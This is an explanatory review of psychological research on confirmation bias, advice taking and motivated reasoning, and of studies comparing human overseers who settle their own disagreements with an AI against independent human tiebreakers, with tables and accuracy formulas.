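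Asking people how much they have changed their mind is a poor way to find out. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) again found that people rated evidence for their own side more highly, and found polarization in the changes that people reported. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after people saw the evidence has found the two sides moving apart. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that real polarization happens but is infrequent.

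The original design also lacked a control group, since every student read one study from each side. Guess and Coppock (2020) fixed this by randomly giving 686 people different pairs of studies: two in favour of deterrence, two against, one of each, or pairs that included an inconclusive one. Replacing two studies against deterrence with two in favour raised belief in deterrence by about one point on a seven-point scale, among supporters and opponents alike. Views on the death penalty itself shifted in the same direction but by less, 0.68 points for supporters and 0.23 for opponents. An experiment with 1,169 people and videos about the minimum wage gave similar results. In a third experiment, on gun control, the evidence hardly changed people's views, perhaps because the survey took place within weeks of the Orlando mass shooting. *Errata on Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects some of the participant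 counts and estimates, but the conclusion is unchanged.

People thus rate contrary evidence harshly but still shift their beliefs towards it. An overseer who has to accept or reject an AI's answer can do both and still make the wrong ruling. A doctor whose confidence in a diagnosis falls from 80% to 60% after reading the AI's objection has taken the objection seriously. But the doctor still keeps the diagnosis, and the adoption rate counts that as a refusal.

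### Looking harder for flaws on the other side

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested scientists on peer review, an ordinary part of their job. He sent 75 guest reviewers of a journal that promoted behaviourist psychology a short manuscript describing an invented experiment. The experiment tested whether rewarding children for an activity later reduces their interest in it, as critics of behaviourism believed and behaviourists denied. All reviewers read the same introduction and methods, but the results differed. One group saw results that supported the behaviourist view. For another group, Mahoney swapped the labels on two of the curves so that the results contradicted it.

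Of the 75 reviewers, 67 replied. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the identical methods 4.2 on average when the results supported behaviourism and 2.4 when they didn't. The average recommendation was to accept with moderate revisions when the results were favourable, and to reject or demand major revisions when they weren't. Reviewers who saw no results were about as generous as those who saw favourable ones.

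Mahoney had also accidentally included a useful error. The methods section divided eight children into groups of three, but the tables showed twelve children. Three of the 12 reviewers who saw results they would welcome pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who saw unwelcome results. These groups are very small, and the pattern is less clear among reviewers who saw ambiguous results, where 54% noticed the error when the discussion favoured behaviourism and only 29% when it opposed it. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from their connection to the journal instead of asking them.

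Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, described how such a difference could arise. In two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, produced more refutations of them and then judged them weaker. Much of the criticism may have been correct, but people who check only one side will find flaws only on that side. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites an analysis of published papers in which 96% of the statistical errors favoured the scientists' own hypotheses, presumably because researchers recheck results that disappoint them. An overseer who reads an AI's objection line by line, but does not reread the original diagnosis as closely, is making the same mistake.

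Later experiments on reviewers mostly varied whether a study found an effect and did not vary the reviewer's beliefs. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from EASE, an association of science editors, summarizes a trial by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the version with a positive finding. They also gave its methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it, much as in Mahoney's study. A later field experiment at a conference, *Metascience on Peer Review*, again tested whether statistical significance affects reviewers. Discover notes that the earlier experiments generally found larger effects than this one. In *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues (2026) asked 800 academics and students to rate an abstract. Statistical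 significance made no reliable difference to the ratings, and only three of the 393 people whose abstract contained a statistical reporting error spotted it.

A preference for positive findings differs from a preference for findings one agrees with. *Nudging accurate scientific communication* measured both by asking people to compare experiments and rate their belief in the hypothesis from −2 to 2. People with no opinion preferred positive results by 0.37 points on the study's scale, and each additional point of belief added 0.29. These estimates imply that firm believers prefer positive results by 0.95 points, while firm disbelievers slightly prefer negative results, by 0.21. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 people predict a study's outcome before reading about it. Participants rated the methods more highly when the results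 matched their prediction. The effect of belief on ratings looks solid, but the size of reviewers' general preference for positive results varies a lot between studies.

### When it is reasonable to resist

None of these ratings proves that anyone reasoned badly. A judge with good evidence for one answer should resist contrary advice and suspect that it is flawed. Physicists who read that a particle has travelled faster than light are usually right to look for an equipment fault, such as a loose cable.

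Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief, shows how far this defence goes. Suppose a reader is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and believes that half of all studies on the subject are sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one 50% of the time. The probability that a study reports no deterrence is then (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3 if deterrence is real, and 0.7 if it is not. A perfectly rational reader who sees such a report would give the study a 34% chance of being sound, compared with 60% for an identical study with the opposite result. An unbiased reader can therefore produce the kind of rating gap that Lord and colleagues found.

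The reader's belief in deterrence must still fall. Multiplying the starting odds of 4 to 1 by 3/7 gives 12 to 7, or a probability of 63%. If the reader then sees an equally good study in favour, the odds return to 4 to 1. Mixed evidence of equal quality should leave this reader where they started, so real polarization would have been hard to justify. Lord and colleagues conceded much of this at the time. They thought it could be reasonable to doubt a surprising study, but not to then use the discounted evidence to become even more certain. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, builds a theory of political persuasion on Bayesian reasoning and supports it with 20 survey experiments.

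The same arithmetic applies to a dispute with an AI. Suppose a judge who is right 80% of the time says A, and an AI that is right 90% of the time says B. Assume also that one of the two answers is correct, that both are equally likely beforehand, and that the judge and the AI make their errors independently. The judge's answer favours A by 4 to 1, and the AI's favours B by 9 to 1. Combined, the odds of A to B are 4 to 9, so A has a probability of 4/13, or about 31%, and the judge should accept B.

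Counting cases gives the same answer. In 100 cases, the judge alone is right in 8 and the AI alone is right in 18, so the AI is right in 18 of their 26 disagreements. If the judge were right 95% of the time and the AI's accuracy were unchanged, the odds would be 19 to 9 in favour of A, and the judge should keep A.

Suppose the 80% judge counts the first view twice. The odds become 4 × 4 to 9, or 16 to 9, so A has a 64% chance of being right. The judge, moderately confident, keeps A. Doing the same in all 26 disagreements would keep 8 right answers and 18 wrong ones. This mistake is easy to make. A radiologist who looks at an X-ray again after the AI objects will probably see what they saw the first time, and may treat the second look as fresh support, even though it is mostly the same evidence read by the same person with the same habits.

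An observer who only sees the judge refuse to yield cannot tell the reasonable 95% judge from the 80% judge who double-counts. To tell them apart, a researcher has to know how accurate both sides are, or compare how people treat the same evidence when it is theirs and when it isn't. Psychologists who study advice have used both methods.

### Advice from others and arguments of one's own

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, asked people general-knowledge questions with numerical answers, such as the year of a historical event. Participants gave an estimate, saw someone else's, and then gave a final one. If a person first says 1840, reads an adviser's 1880 and settles on 1852, they have moved 12 of the 40 years toward the advice, giving it a weight of 30%. Participants generally moved less than halfway toward the advice. They gave more weight to better advisers,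 but an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

An individual participant may have good reason to discount advice, but participants as a group usually don't. If the advice comes from people like themselves, the advisers are on average as accurate as they are, so the typical weight on advice should be around one half. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested that people give their own view more weight because they know their own reasons for it but not the adviser's. That would be an understandable mistake, and an AI could reduce it by giving its reasons.

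The basic result has replicated many times, though its size varies. A 2022 meta-analysis of 129 datasets by Bailey and colleagues put the average weight of advice at 39%. That average can mislead because, as Soll and Larrick (2009) showed in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, people often keep their own estimate unchanged and sometimes adopt the other one entirely. An overseer ruling on a yes-or-no question has only those two options, so the average weight does not predict how often overseers will yield.

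*Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), a review for the French data protection authority, notes that people gave algorithmic advice less weight when it contradicted their own opinion, but did not ignore it. Barot adds that someone who has already reached a decision may find it "costly" to change. This suggests that people should see the AI's answer first. But in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), incorrect advice from a supposed AI system did more harm when people saw it before giving their own judgment. The 150 participants, in Spain, were judging whether defendants were guilty.

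In that experiment the advice was wrong, so people could only gain by sticking to their first answer. The experiment therefore tested whether people resist wrong advice, but not whether they adopt correct advice. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and others in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw the prediction of a program with a stated accuracy of 68%. Participants changed only a minority of their predictions. If someone who is also right 68% of the time disagrees with the program, each is equally likely to be right, so the person has no reason to switch. Without knowing the participants' accuracy, one can't call their reluctance to switch a bias.

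In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) gave people short logic problems about a shop's fruit and vegetables. Participants answered each problem and wrote down their argument. Later they saw other people's answers and arguments and decided whether to change their own answers. For one problem, the researchers secretly told each participant that he or she had given a different answer, and presented the participant's real answer and argument as another person's.

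Some participants noticed that the argument presented as someone else's was their own. Among those who did not, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, so people were better at telling good arguments from bad when they believed someone else had made them.

The Bayesian objection is weaker here. Participants who believed they had given a different answer had some reason to keep it, but they had earlier found the same argument good enough to write down, and a logic problem contains everything needed to check it. The second experiment repeated the first with almost the same result, though the same team ran both. Leaving out the people who noticed the switch could bias the result in either direction, because they may have been more attached to their arguments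 or more attentive.

The experiment by Trouche and colleagues supports two predictions about AI oversight. Overseers may examine an AI's arguments quite competently, since they treat those as another person's. They are more likely to fail at examining their own arguments, and a colleague who sees both arguments without knowing whose they are could examine the overseer's better. The experiment did not test this use of a colleague, and logic problems are unusual in that the better argument can be proved correct.

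### A judge who misreads objections

Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, turned the laboratory findings into a mathematical model. A judge must choose between two answers and initially considers them equally likely. Independent signals then arrive one at a time, each pointing to the right answer with probability θ. Once the judge leans towards an answer, the judge reads every supporting signal correctly but misreads each contrary signal as a supporting one with probability *q*. The judge is unaware of the misreading and applies Bayes' rule correctly to the signals as perceived.

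Suppose that the judge has come to lean towards the wrong answer. A new signal appears to support it in two cases: the signal really is misleading, with probability 1 − θ, or it is correct and the judge misreads it, with probability θ*q*. If these add up to more than one half, the judge will tend to grow more certain of the wrong answer as evidence accumulates. That happens when

*q* > 1 − 1/(2θ).

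If signals are right 80% of the time, the threshold is misreading 37.5% of contrary signals. In the model, about 9% of judges who misread half of them become permanently convinced of the wrong answer. A judge who read every signal correctly would almost certainly reach the right answer given enough signals.

The model also implies that an onlooker who knows the judge's habit can draw the opposite conclusion from the same remembered signals. Suppose the judge remembers three signals for A followed by two for B, and therefore considers A 80% likely. The onlooker would count the first signal for A at 4 to 1, because the judge had no opinion yet. The next two might be misread signals for B, so they count for only 1.5 to 1 each. The two signals for B count for the full 4 to 1 each, because a judge leaning toward A would not have misread a signal for A as one for B. The odds for A are then (4 ×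 1.5 × 1.5) to (4 × 4), or 9 to 16, which makes B 64% likely.

Misreading evidence calls for a different remedy from counting one's own view twice. A judge who double-counts has understood the objection, and could correct the error by checking the AI's track record and reweighing the evidence. Reweighing would not help a judge who has misread the evidence, because they believe it supported them all along.

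It isn't clear how often people misread evidence this badly. In the model, a contrary signal still moves beliefs in the right direction on average, measured in log odds, as long as *q* is below one half. Guess and Coppock's results therefore rule out a very high *q* for clear statistical findings, but not a moderate one. An overseer is also unlikely to mistake the message "this diagnosis is wrong" for agreement, but could misread the evidence behind it, such as a faint shadow on a scan or a patient's vague description of pain.

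### Wanting an answer and expecting it

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, proposed that people who want to reach a particular conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and believe it only if they can. Wanting the conclusion affects which memories they search, which rules of reasoning they apply and which evidence they examine. When people instead have a strong reason to be accurate, they tend to think harder and use better methods, although this doesn't correct errors that come from not knowing a better method.

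In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee found it less convincing than women who drank little, but there was no such difference among men. If these women had resisted the article only because they already believed coffee was safe, men who drank a lot of coffee should have resisted it too. The women more likely resisted it because it threatened them and not the men.

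To tell motivated reasoning from confirmation bias, an experiment must separate what people want from what they expect, which usually go together. *Peer reviews of peer reviews* reports that authors rated reviews of their own papers 1.4 points higher, on a seven-point scale, when the reviews recommended acceptance rather than rejection. The authors had no direct incentive to do so, since their ratings affected neither the reviewers nor the decision. But authors normally believe their papers are good and also want others to think so, and either the belief or the desire could explain the gap.

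*The Heart Trumps the Head* (Tappin, van der Leer and McKay, 2017) separated the effect of wanting a conclusion from the effect of already believing it. Before the 2016 presidential election, 900 Americans said which candidate they wanted to win and which they expected to win. For some people these were different candidates. Participants then read polling results. They changed their expectations more after polls that favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not the polls matched what they had expected. There was little sign of a separate confirmation bias. Elections are an emotional subject, though, and the effect may be weaker in disputes that most people care less about, such as how to read an X-ray.

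In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly assigned people to be the plaintiff or the defendant in a dispute over a motorcycle accident. They gave both sides the same case file and paid them for accurately predicting what a real judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants. The gap was much larger when people knew their role before they read the file, and 72% of those pairs reached a settlement, compared with 94% of the pairs who learned their roles afterwards. Since the roles were random, earlier beliefs could not explain the difference. People seem to have read the file differently once they had a side. This is a stronger argument for a judge without a stake than any of the death-penalty studies provide.

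An experiment on AI oversight could use the same method. Researchers could have overseers answer a set of questions, show them contrary answers from an AI, and pay half of them only for correct final rulings. The other half would also earn a bonus each time they kept their first answer. Random assignment would make the two groups' beliefs alike on average, so any extra resistance in the second group would come from the bonus. Some overseers might knowingly reject good advice to earn it, so researchers should also ask them privately how likely their first answer is to be correct, and pay them for the accuracy of that estimate.

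If the first group resisted the evidence more than Bayes' rule allows, the cause would be harder to classify. It could be confirmation bias, or motivated reasoning driven by a wish to have been right that no bonus can cancel. Having some overseers review a stranger's first answer instead of their own would help separate the two. The distinction matters in practice because changing the rewards might reduce motivated reasoning but not confirmation bias.

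### The bias blind spot

An overseer who noticed their own bias could pass the case to somebody else, but *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) found that people are bad at noticing it. Students and travellers who were given descriptions of several biases rated themselves as less susceptible than the average person. In another experiment, most students who had rated themselves better than their peers on various traits still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading that people tend to rate themselves this way.

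Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of these experiments as part of a preregistered project with 969 participants. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, this was reportedly the first direct replication of a finding with nearly a thousand citations. Participants again considered themselves less biased than others, by a large margin of about one standard deviation. They also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings, by about a third of a standard deviation, which the original study had not found. *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, therefore records the outcome as mixed. Ordinary self-flattery may explain some of the blind spot, but the gap for biases was about three times as large as the gap for shortcomings.

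Other studies find the effect well beyond American students. *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* (Elashi and Mills, 2015) reports it in 88 children aged seven to ten. In *Biases in ecological research*, scientists thought their own studies were much less at risk of bias than other people's, and the gap was twice as large among senior scientists as among those early in their careers. Organizations often choose overseers by seniority. The survey doesn't show whether the senior scientists were wrong, since they may have learned to avoid some biases, but probably not as thoroughly as they believed.

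The blind spot makes voluntary recusal unreliable, and it also weakens training that only informs overseers about bias. In later work, Babcock and colleagues told negotiators about self-serving bias. The negotiators came to expect it of their opponents but did not correct their own predictions.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, tried a remedy that doesn't depend on people recognizing their own bias. They used the death-penalty studies again and told some students to be as objective as possible, and to think of themselves as a judge or juror weighing all the evidence impartially. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the same study just as high or low if its results had supported the other side.

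Students asked to be impartial rated the studies about as lopsidedly as students given no special instructions. Asking students to imagine the opposite result largely removed the lopsidedness. A parallel experiment on first impressions of a person's character had a similar outcome, as did giving students materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. An organization that reminds overseers to be fair is in effect asking them to be impartial, which did little to change the students' ratings.

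Later support for the remedy comes mainly from related tasks. O'Brien (2009), in *Prime Suspect*, had people read a mock police file and asked some of them to name a suspect partway through. Naming a suspect made them favour evidence against that person. Writing down why their suspicion might be wrong counteracted this, but naming other suspects did not. This supports the suggestion that recording an early answer strengthens attachment to it, and indicates that the remedy has to challenge that answer directly. In the motorcycle case, Babcock and colleagues found that having people list the weaknesses of their own side brought the two sides' predictions closer together and led to more settlements.

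Asking people to list too many alternatives can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, asked people to list either two or ten ways in which an event could have turned out differently. People found it difficult to list ten, and took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome had been inevitable. An overseer who is confident in a diagnosis and has little time could likewise take difficulty in listing objections as a sign that the diagnosis is right, so a form with space for one good objection is probably better than a form with space for ten.

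It is less certain that the remedy makes people more accurate. Lord and colleagues measured how students rated the studies. A careful Bayesian reader would also rate a study with a surprising result somewhat lower, so equal ratings for both sides may overcorrect. The death-penalty task also had no known right answer, so it could not show whether students got better at telling good evidence from bad or simply favored their own side less. In a dispute with an AI, the second effect would lead overseers to keep fewer of their own wrong answers but adopt more of the AI's. Barot recommends that overseers compare their answer with the system's instead of trying to confirm their own, but thinking of good reasons against one's own answer takes knowledge that the overseer may lack. An AI can supply those reasons, and researchers have begun testing overseers who see arguments for both answers.

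## Deciding one's own disagreement with an AI compared with an independent tiebreaker

An organization that doubts whether its overseers can weigh an AI's objection fairly could have someone else settle the disagreement. Berger and colleagues compared this option with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and accepts or rejects it. In their alternative, called a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI answer the same question separately. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person answers the question without knowing what the AI said, and that answer is final. Andersen and colleagues proposed the idea in *Confirmation trees* (2023), partly so that a human expert would still approve every decision.

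Berger and colleagues simulated the tiebreaker procedure using ten existing datasets, with 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. For each case, they took the answers people had given without AI advice, formed every possible pair of people, and worked out what the procedure would have decided. They compared its accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice on the same cases. The last column of the table gives the difference in percentage points.

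| Task | People | Cases | AI accuracy | Second person needed | Gain from tiebreaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 80 online workers | 319 | 87% | 49% | 6.6 |
| Criminal rearrest | 271 online workers | 1,983 | 67% | 38% | 5.8 |
| Skin cancer, smaller study | 20 dermatologists | 24 | 83% | 35% | 4.7 |
| Deepfake videos | 304 online participants | 54 | 78% | 42% | 4.6 |
| Skin cancer, larger study | 109 dermatologists | 196 | 80% | 33% | 3.3 |
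| False headlines | 241 US adults | 40 | 52% | 48% | 3.0 |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 10 endoscopists | 504 | 79% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Tone of book reviews | 91 online workers | 50 | 84% | 22% | 2.2 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 11 endoscopists | 504 | 79% | 25% | 1.1 |
| Tone of beer reviews | 92 online workers | 50 | 84% | 30% | 0.3 |

In every dataset, tiebreaking was more accurate than having people settle their own disagreements with the AI. The pooled gain was 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), although the individual intervals for the headlines, the beer reviews, the smaller skin cancer study and the non-expert colonoscopies all include zero. Tiebreaking requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, according to the main text (the supplement gives 20% for expert colonoscopies). It therefore uses more human judgment, and some of the gain may come simply from adding a second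 person.

The rearrest predictions also dominate the pooled figure because they account for 62% of the cases. Weighting each dataset's gain by its number of cases gives about 4.5 points, close to the pooled estimate, but weighting all ten datasets equally gives only 3.4 points.

### Explanations and skill

Developers often hope that people will handle AI advice better if it comes with an explanation. Four of the datasets included explained advice, in 16 versions, which added another 50,390 judgments. Berger and colleagues report that tiebreaking was more accurate than explained advice in 11 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three.

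The 11 wins are weaker evidence than they appear. In three of them, people saw highlighted words or example reviews without the AI's verdict, so they had no AI answer to accept or reject. In seven of the other eight, the 95% interval includes zero. The exception is the larger skin cancer study, where tiebreaking gained about three points even though explanations made dermatologists no more accurate than plain advice did.

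All three losses came from the fake hotel reviews. People working without help got 51% of these right, barely better than chance, while the AI got 87%. A tiebreaker who is nearly guessing rejects about half of the AI's correct answers.

The tiebreaker's skill mattered a great deal in general. Berger and colleagues divided people into three equal groups by their accuracy without AI, using the five studies in which the same people had answered with and without advice. Averaged over all possible tiebreakers, the procedure beat advice by 8 points for the least accurate group, 3.2 for the middle group and 1.9 for the most accurate. The averages hide some losses:

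| First person | Weak tiebreaker | Middling tiebreaker | Strong tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Middling | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

An organization with a few excellent people should therefore let them break ties, since they would see only the disputed cases. But the advantage of strong tiebreakers is probably somewhat smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers ranked people on the same answers they then used as tiebreaks, so some of the strong group were just lucky on those cases.

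### Which errors each judge corrects

The gain from using tiebreakers came from disagreements in which the AI was right. In these, people switched to the AI's correct answer 34% of the time, while tiebreakers reached it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people kept their correct answer in 80% of disagreements, while tiebreakers reached the correct answer in 47%. Averaged across the datasets, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements per 100 cases and wrong in about 13.

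| Who rules | Correct when AI is right (of 21) | Correct when AI is wrong (of 13) | Total correct (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person who disagreed | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Independent tiebreaker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| Nobody: the AI's answer stands | 21.0 | 0 | 21.0 |

The tiebreaker gets about 3.5 more disagreements right per 100 cases, or about one more for every ten tiebreaks. But on these averages, always accepting the AI's answer would do just as well without needing a second person. Using a tiebreaker instead of the AI alone therefore needs another justification, such as a legal requirement for human approval or a task in which the AI is weaker.

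To find the break-even point between the two human judges, let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. The tiebreaker gains 0.71 − 0.34 = 0.37 correct rulings per disagreement when the AI is right and loses 0.80 − 0.47 = 0.33 when it is wrong. The two cancel out when

0.37*p* = 0.33(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.33/0.70 ≈ 47%.

In the ten datasets, the AI was right in 21 of 34 disagreements, or 62%, which is well above the break-even point. By the same method, the tiebreaker beats automatic acceptance only when *p* is below about 62%. With these rates, the tiebreaker is the best of the three options when the AI is right in 47% to 62% of disagreements.

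These limits apply to disagreements, and an AI's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how often it is right when it disagrees with someone. If errors are independent, an AI that is right 80% of the time is right in only 31% of its disagreements with an expert who is right 90% of the time. The limits would also change with expert tiebreakers, who would have better rates than the 71% and 47% measured here.

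The simple sum gives a gain of 3.5 points per 100 cases, compared with the pooled estimate of 4.45. The sum uses averages that count each dataset equally, so it is close to the equally weighted gain of 3.4, while the pooled estimate gives more weight to datasets with many cases. Multiplying averages also ignores any tendency for low adoption and frequent disagreement to occur in the same datasets. Finally, the sum leaves out people who abandon a correct answer that the AI shares. Advised people can do this, but the tiebreak procedure prevents it by making agreement final.

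Some of the rates are indirect estimates. In four datasets, participants did not record an answer before seeing the AI's, so Berger and colleagues compared an advised group with an unadvised one. If 40% of unadvised people disagreed with the AI about a case but only 30% of advised people did, they counted adoption as 25%, because a quarter of the disagreement had disappeared. In the headlines data, they also followed the original researchers in scoring the AI as wrong whenever it was unsure, and it was unsure about 65% of the true headlines. This scoring treats people who kept a correct answer when the AI was unsure as if they had resisted bad advice.

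### The accuracy formula and its weak point

As before, let *h* be the accuracy of a person alone and *m* the accuracy of the machine. Suppose everyone is equally accurate and all errors are independent. The procedure reaches the right answer in three ways: the first person and the AI are both right, the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, or the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. Adding these up gives

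accuracy = *hm* + *h*(1 − *m*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*mh*.

If people are right 70% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, the first person and the AI are both right in 56% of cases. An independent second person, called in when they disagree, correctly sides with the first person in another 9.8% of cases and with the AI in another 16.8%, which brings the total to 82.6%. The first person and the AI disagree in 38% of cases, so each decision takes 1.38 people on average. A majority vote of three people, with the third called in only if the first two disagree, would take 2.42 people on average and be right 78.4% of the time.

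The procedure can be right more often than the AI here because it overrules the AI only when two people agree against it. One person's odds of being right are 7 to 3, so two independent people who agree have odds of 49 to 9, or about 5.4 to 1, compared with the AI's 4 to 1. Once the AI is right more than about 84.5% of the time, its odds exceed 5.4 to 1, and two such people should no longer overrule it.

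However, people trained in the same way often make the same mistakes, which makes the second opinion less useful. A companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), models this by assuming that the second person copies the first in some share of cases and answers independently in the rest. When both people are equally accurate, that share equals Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

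Take a kappa of 0.3 between the two people, and keep the AI's errors independent. If the first person is right, the second is now right 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.7) = 79% of the time. If the first is wrong, the second is right only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. The procedure's accuracy becomes

0.56 + (0.14 × 0.79) + (0.24 × 0.49) ≈ 78.8%,

which is worse than the AI alone. In this example a kappa of about 0.21 is enough to wipe out the advantage over the AI. The second person now has an adoption rate of 49% and a retention rate of 79%, and so behaves much like a stubborn overseer, despite having no earlier answer to defend.

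A blind tiebreaker cannot copy the AI's mistakes but can still make the same ones. Tiebreakers were right in 71% of disagreements when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong. If all errors were independent, these rates would be equal. They probably differ because questions that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. Showing people the AI's answer can also make decisions worse if they mistake repeated evidence for an independent second opinion, according to *Stronger AI Can Make Human-AI Collab Worse* (Nour ITS, 2026), a news report on research at MIT.

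The companion paper tests the procedure on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The procedure beat a majority vote of three people by 2.3 to 10.4 points and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but the AI alone was more accurate on all six datasets. On five of them, people's answers were more like each other's than like the AI's, so the second person added less than the independence formula assumes.

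Berger and colleagues also identify conditions in which the procedure does worse than people working without AI. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI only 60%, the formula gives 74.2%, below the three-person vote's 78.4%. When people and the AI make nearly identical decisions, the procedure cannot beat both the vote and the AI. *In search for complementarity* (Berger, Andersen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of deepfakes, repeat offending and skin tumours, reports that with high-performing people the procedure could outperform both the algorithm and human-only groups, because skilled people disagreed with the algorithm on the right cases.

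An organization can also adjust the procedure to favor the errors it minds least by changing how readily the AI calls a case positive. At one extreme, the AI calls every mole cancerous, and the procedure reports cancer if either person does. At the other, the AI never reports cancer, and the procedure reports it only if both people do. This is useful in screening, where a missed cancer usually does more harm than a false alarm.

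### Too stubborn, or unable to tell?

Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory to ask whether advised people did worse than tiebreakers because they couldn't tell good advice from bad (a low *d′*) or because they rejected too much of both (a high *c*). For each combination of human and AI accuracy, the model gives the *d′* and *c* an overseer needs to match the tiebreak procedure.

The answer differs by task. For the fake hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people, accepting more advice would have been enough to catch up. For the book reviews, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, and people's response bias was already close to neutral. Overseers there could have caught up only by becoming much better at telling when the AI was right. Neither explanations nor greater skill consistently improved how people used advice.

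The model identified the more accurate procedure in 37 of 41 comparisons. Since the researchers took the accuracies and response rates from the same data, this mainly confirms that the model's simplifying assumptions cause little error.

Applying the formulas for *d′* and *c* to the average rates gives overseers (34% and 80%) a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of +0.63, and tiebreakers (71% and 47%) a *d′* of about 0.48 and a *c* of −0.31. Tiebreakers were therefore hardly better at telling when the AI was right, and mostly just sided with it more often. An overseer with unchanged discrimination but the tiebreaker's response bias would get about 20.7 of the 34 disagreements right, which closes most of the gap between the overseers' 17.5 and the tiebreakers' 21.

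This calculation is rough, because averaging over ten different tasks can hide good discrimination within each. If it is broadly right, persuading overseers to defer more often would achieve much of what the tiebreaker does, without the extra staff. But even with the ideal response bias, an overseer with a *d′* of 0.43 would get only about 21.5 disagreements right, hardly better than accepting every AI answer unread.

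Other experiments suggest that response bias is easier to change than discrimination. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the presentation of the AI's advice affected how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. People overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of the overridden advice was correct. That ratio alone doesn't prove that people were stubborn, because an accurate AI gives them more correct advice to override.

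*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) offers an explanation for the reluctance. Participants judged whether factual statements were true, with and without an AI's estimate. They responded to the AI's estimate about as strongly as they should have, but trusted their own information too much. This resembles counting one's own view twice, and telling overseers how accurate the AI is would not fix it.

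### Why the comparison cannot isolate the prior position

Unlike the first judge, the tiebreaker has no prior position and doesn't see the AI's answer. Either difference could explain the rise in adoption from 34% to 71%. A new judge who saw the AI's answer might do better than the blind tiebreaker by checking the AI's reasoning, or worse by following it too readily.

There is also a selection effect. Overseers could adopt a correct AI answer only if they had just got the case wrong, so they were more likely to lack the necessary knowledge than the tiebreakers, who were ordinary members of the pool. Overseers could keep a correct answer only if they already had one, whereas the tiebreaker had to find it. Even perfectly rational overseers might therefore adopt correct answers less often than tiebreakers and keep them more often, especially since good evidence for one's first answer is a sound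 reason to resist advice.

The strength of people's prior positions also varied between datasets. In the rearrest, deepfake and smaller skin cancer studies, people gave an answer, saw the AI's and could then revise their own. In the colonoscopy studies, doctors had given their first answers at least two weeks before they saw the AI's. Tiebreaking gained an average of 5.0 points in the first three datasets and 2.7 in the other seven. This would be expected if defending a fresh answer does harm, but the tasks differ in so many other ways that the pattern is only weak evidence.

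An earlier skin cancer study points to a different cause. The project page *Hybrid Confirmation Trees* attributes the tiebreakers' advantage over AI advice to advised people copying the AI's mistakes. In the ten datasets, by contrast, advised people resisted the AI's mistakes better than tiebreakers did but lost accuracy by rejecting its correct answers.

Simulated tiebreakers may also behave differently from real ones. A real tiebreaker, such as a member of a hospital panel that settles disagreements, would usually know that the case was in dispute and would see a long run of difficult cases. The person who first judged the case might take less care, knowing that a colleague would catch mistakes. People who receive AI advice may also improve with practice. *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes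 a reanalysis suggesting that earlier assessments of such teams were too pessimistic because they overlooked learning.

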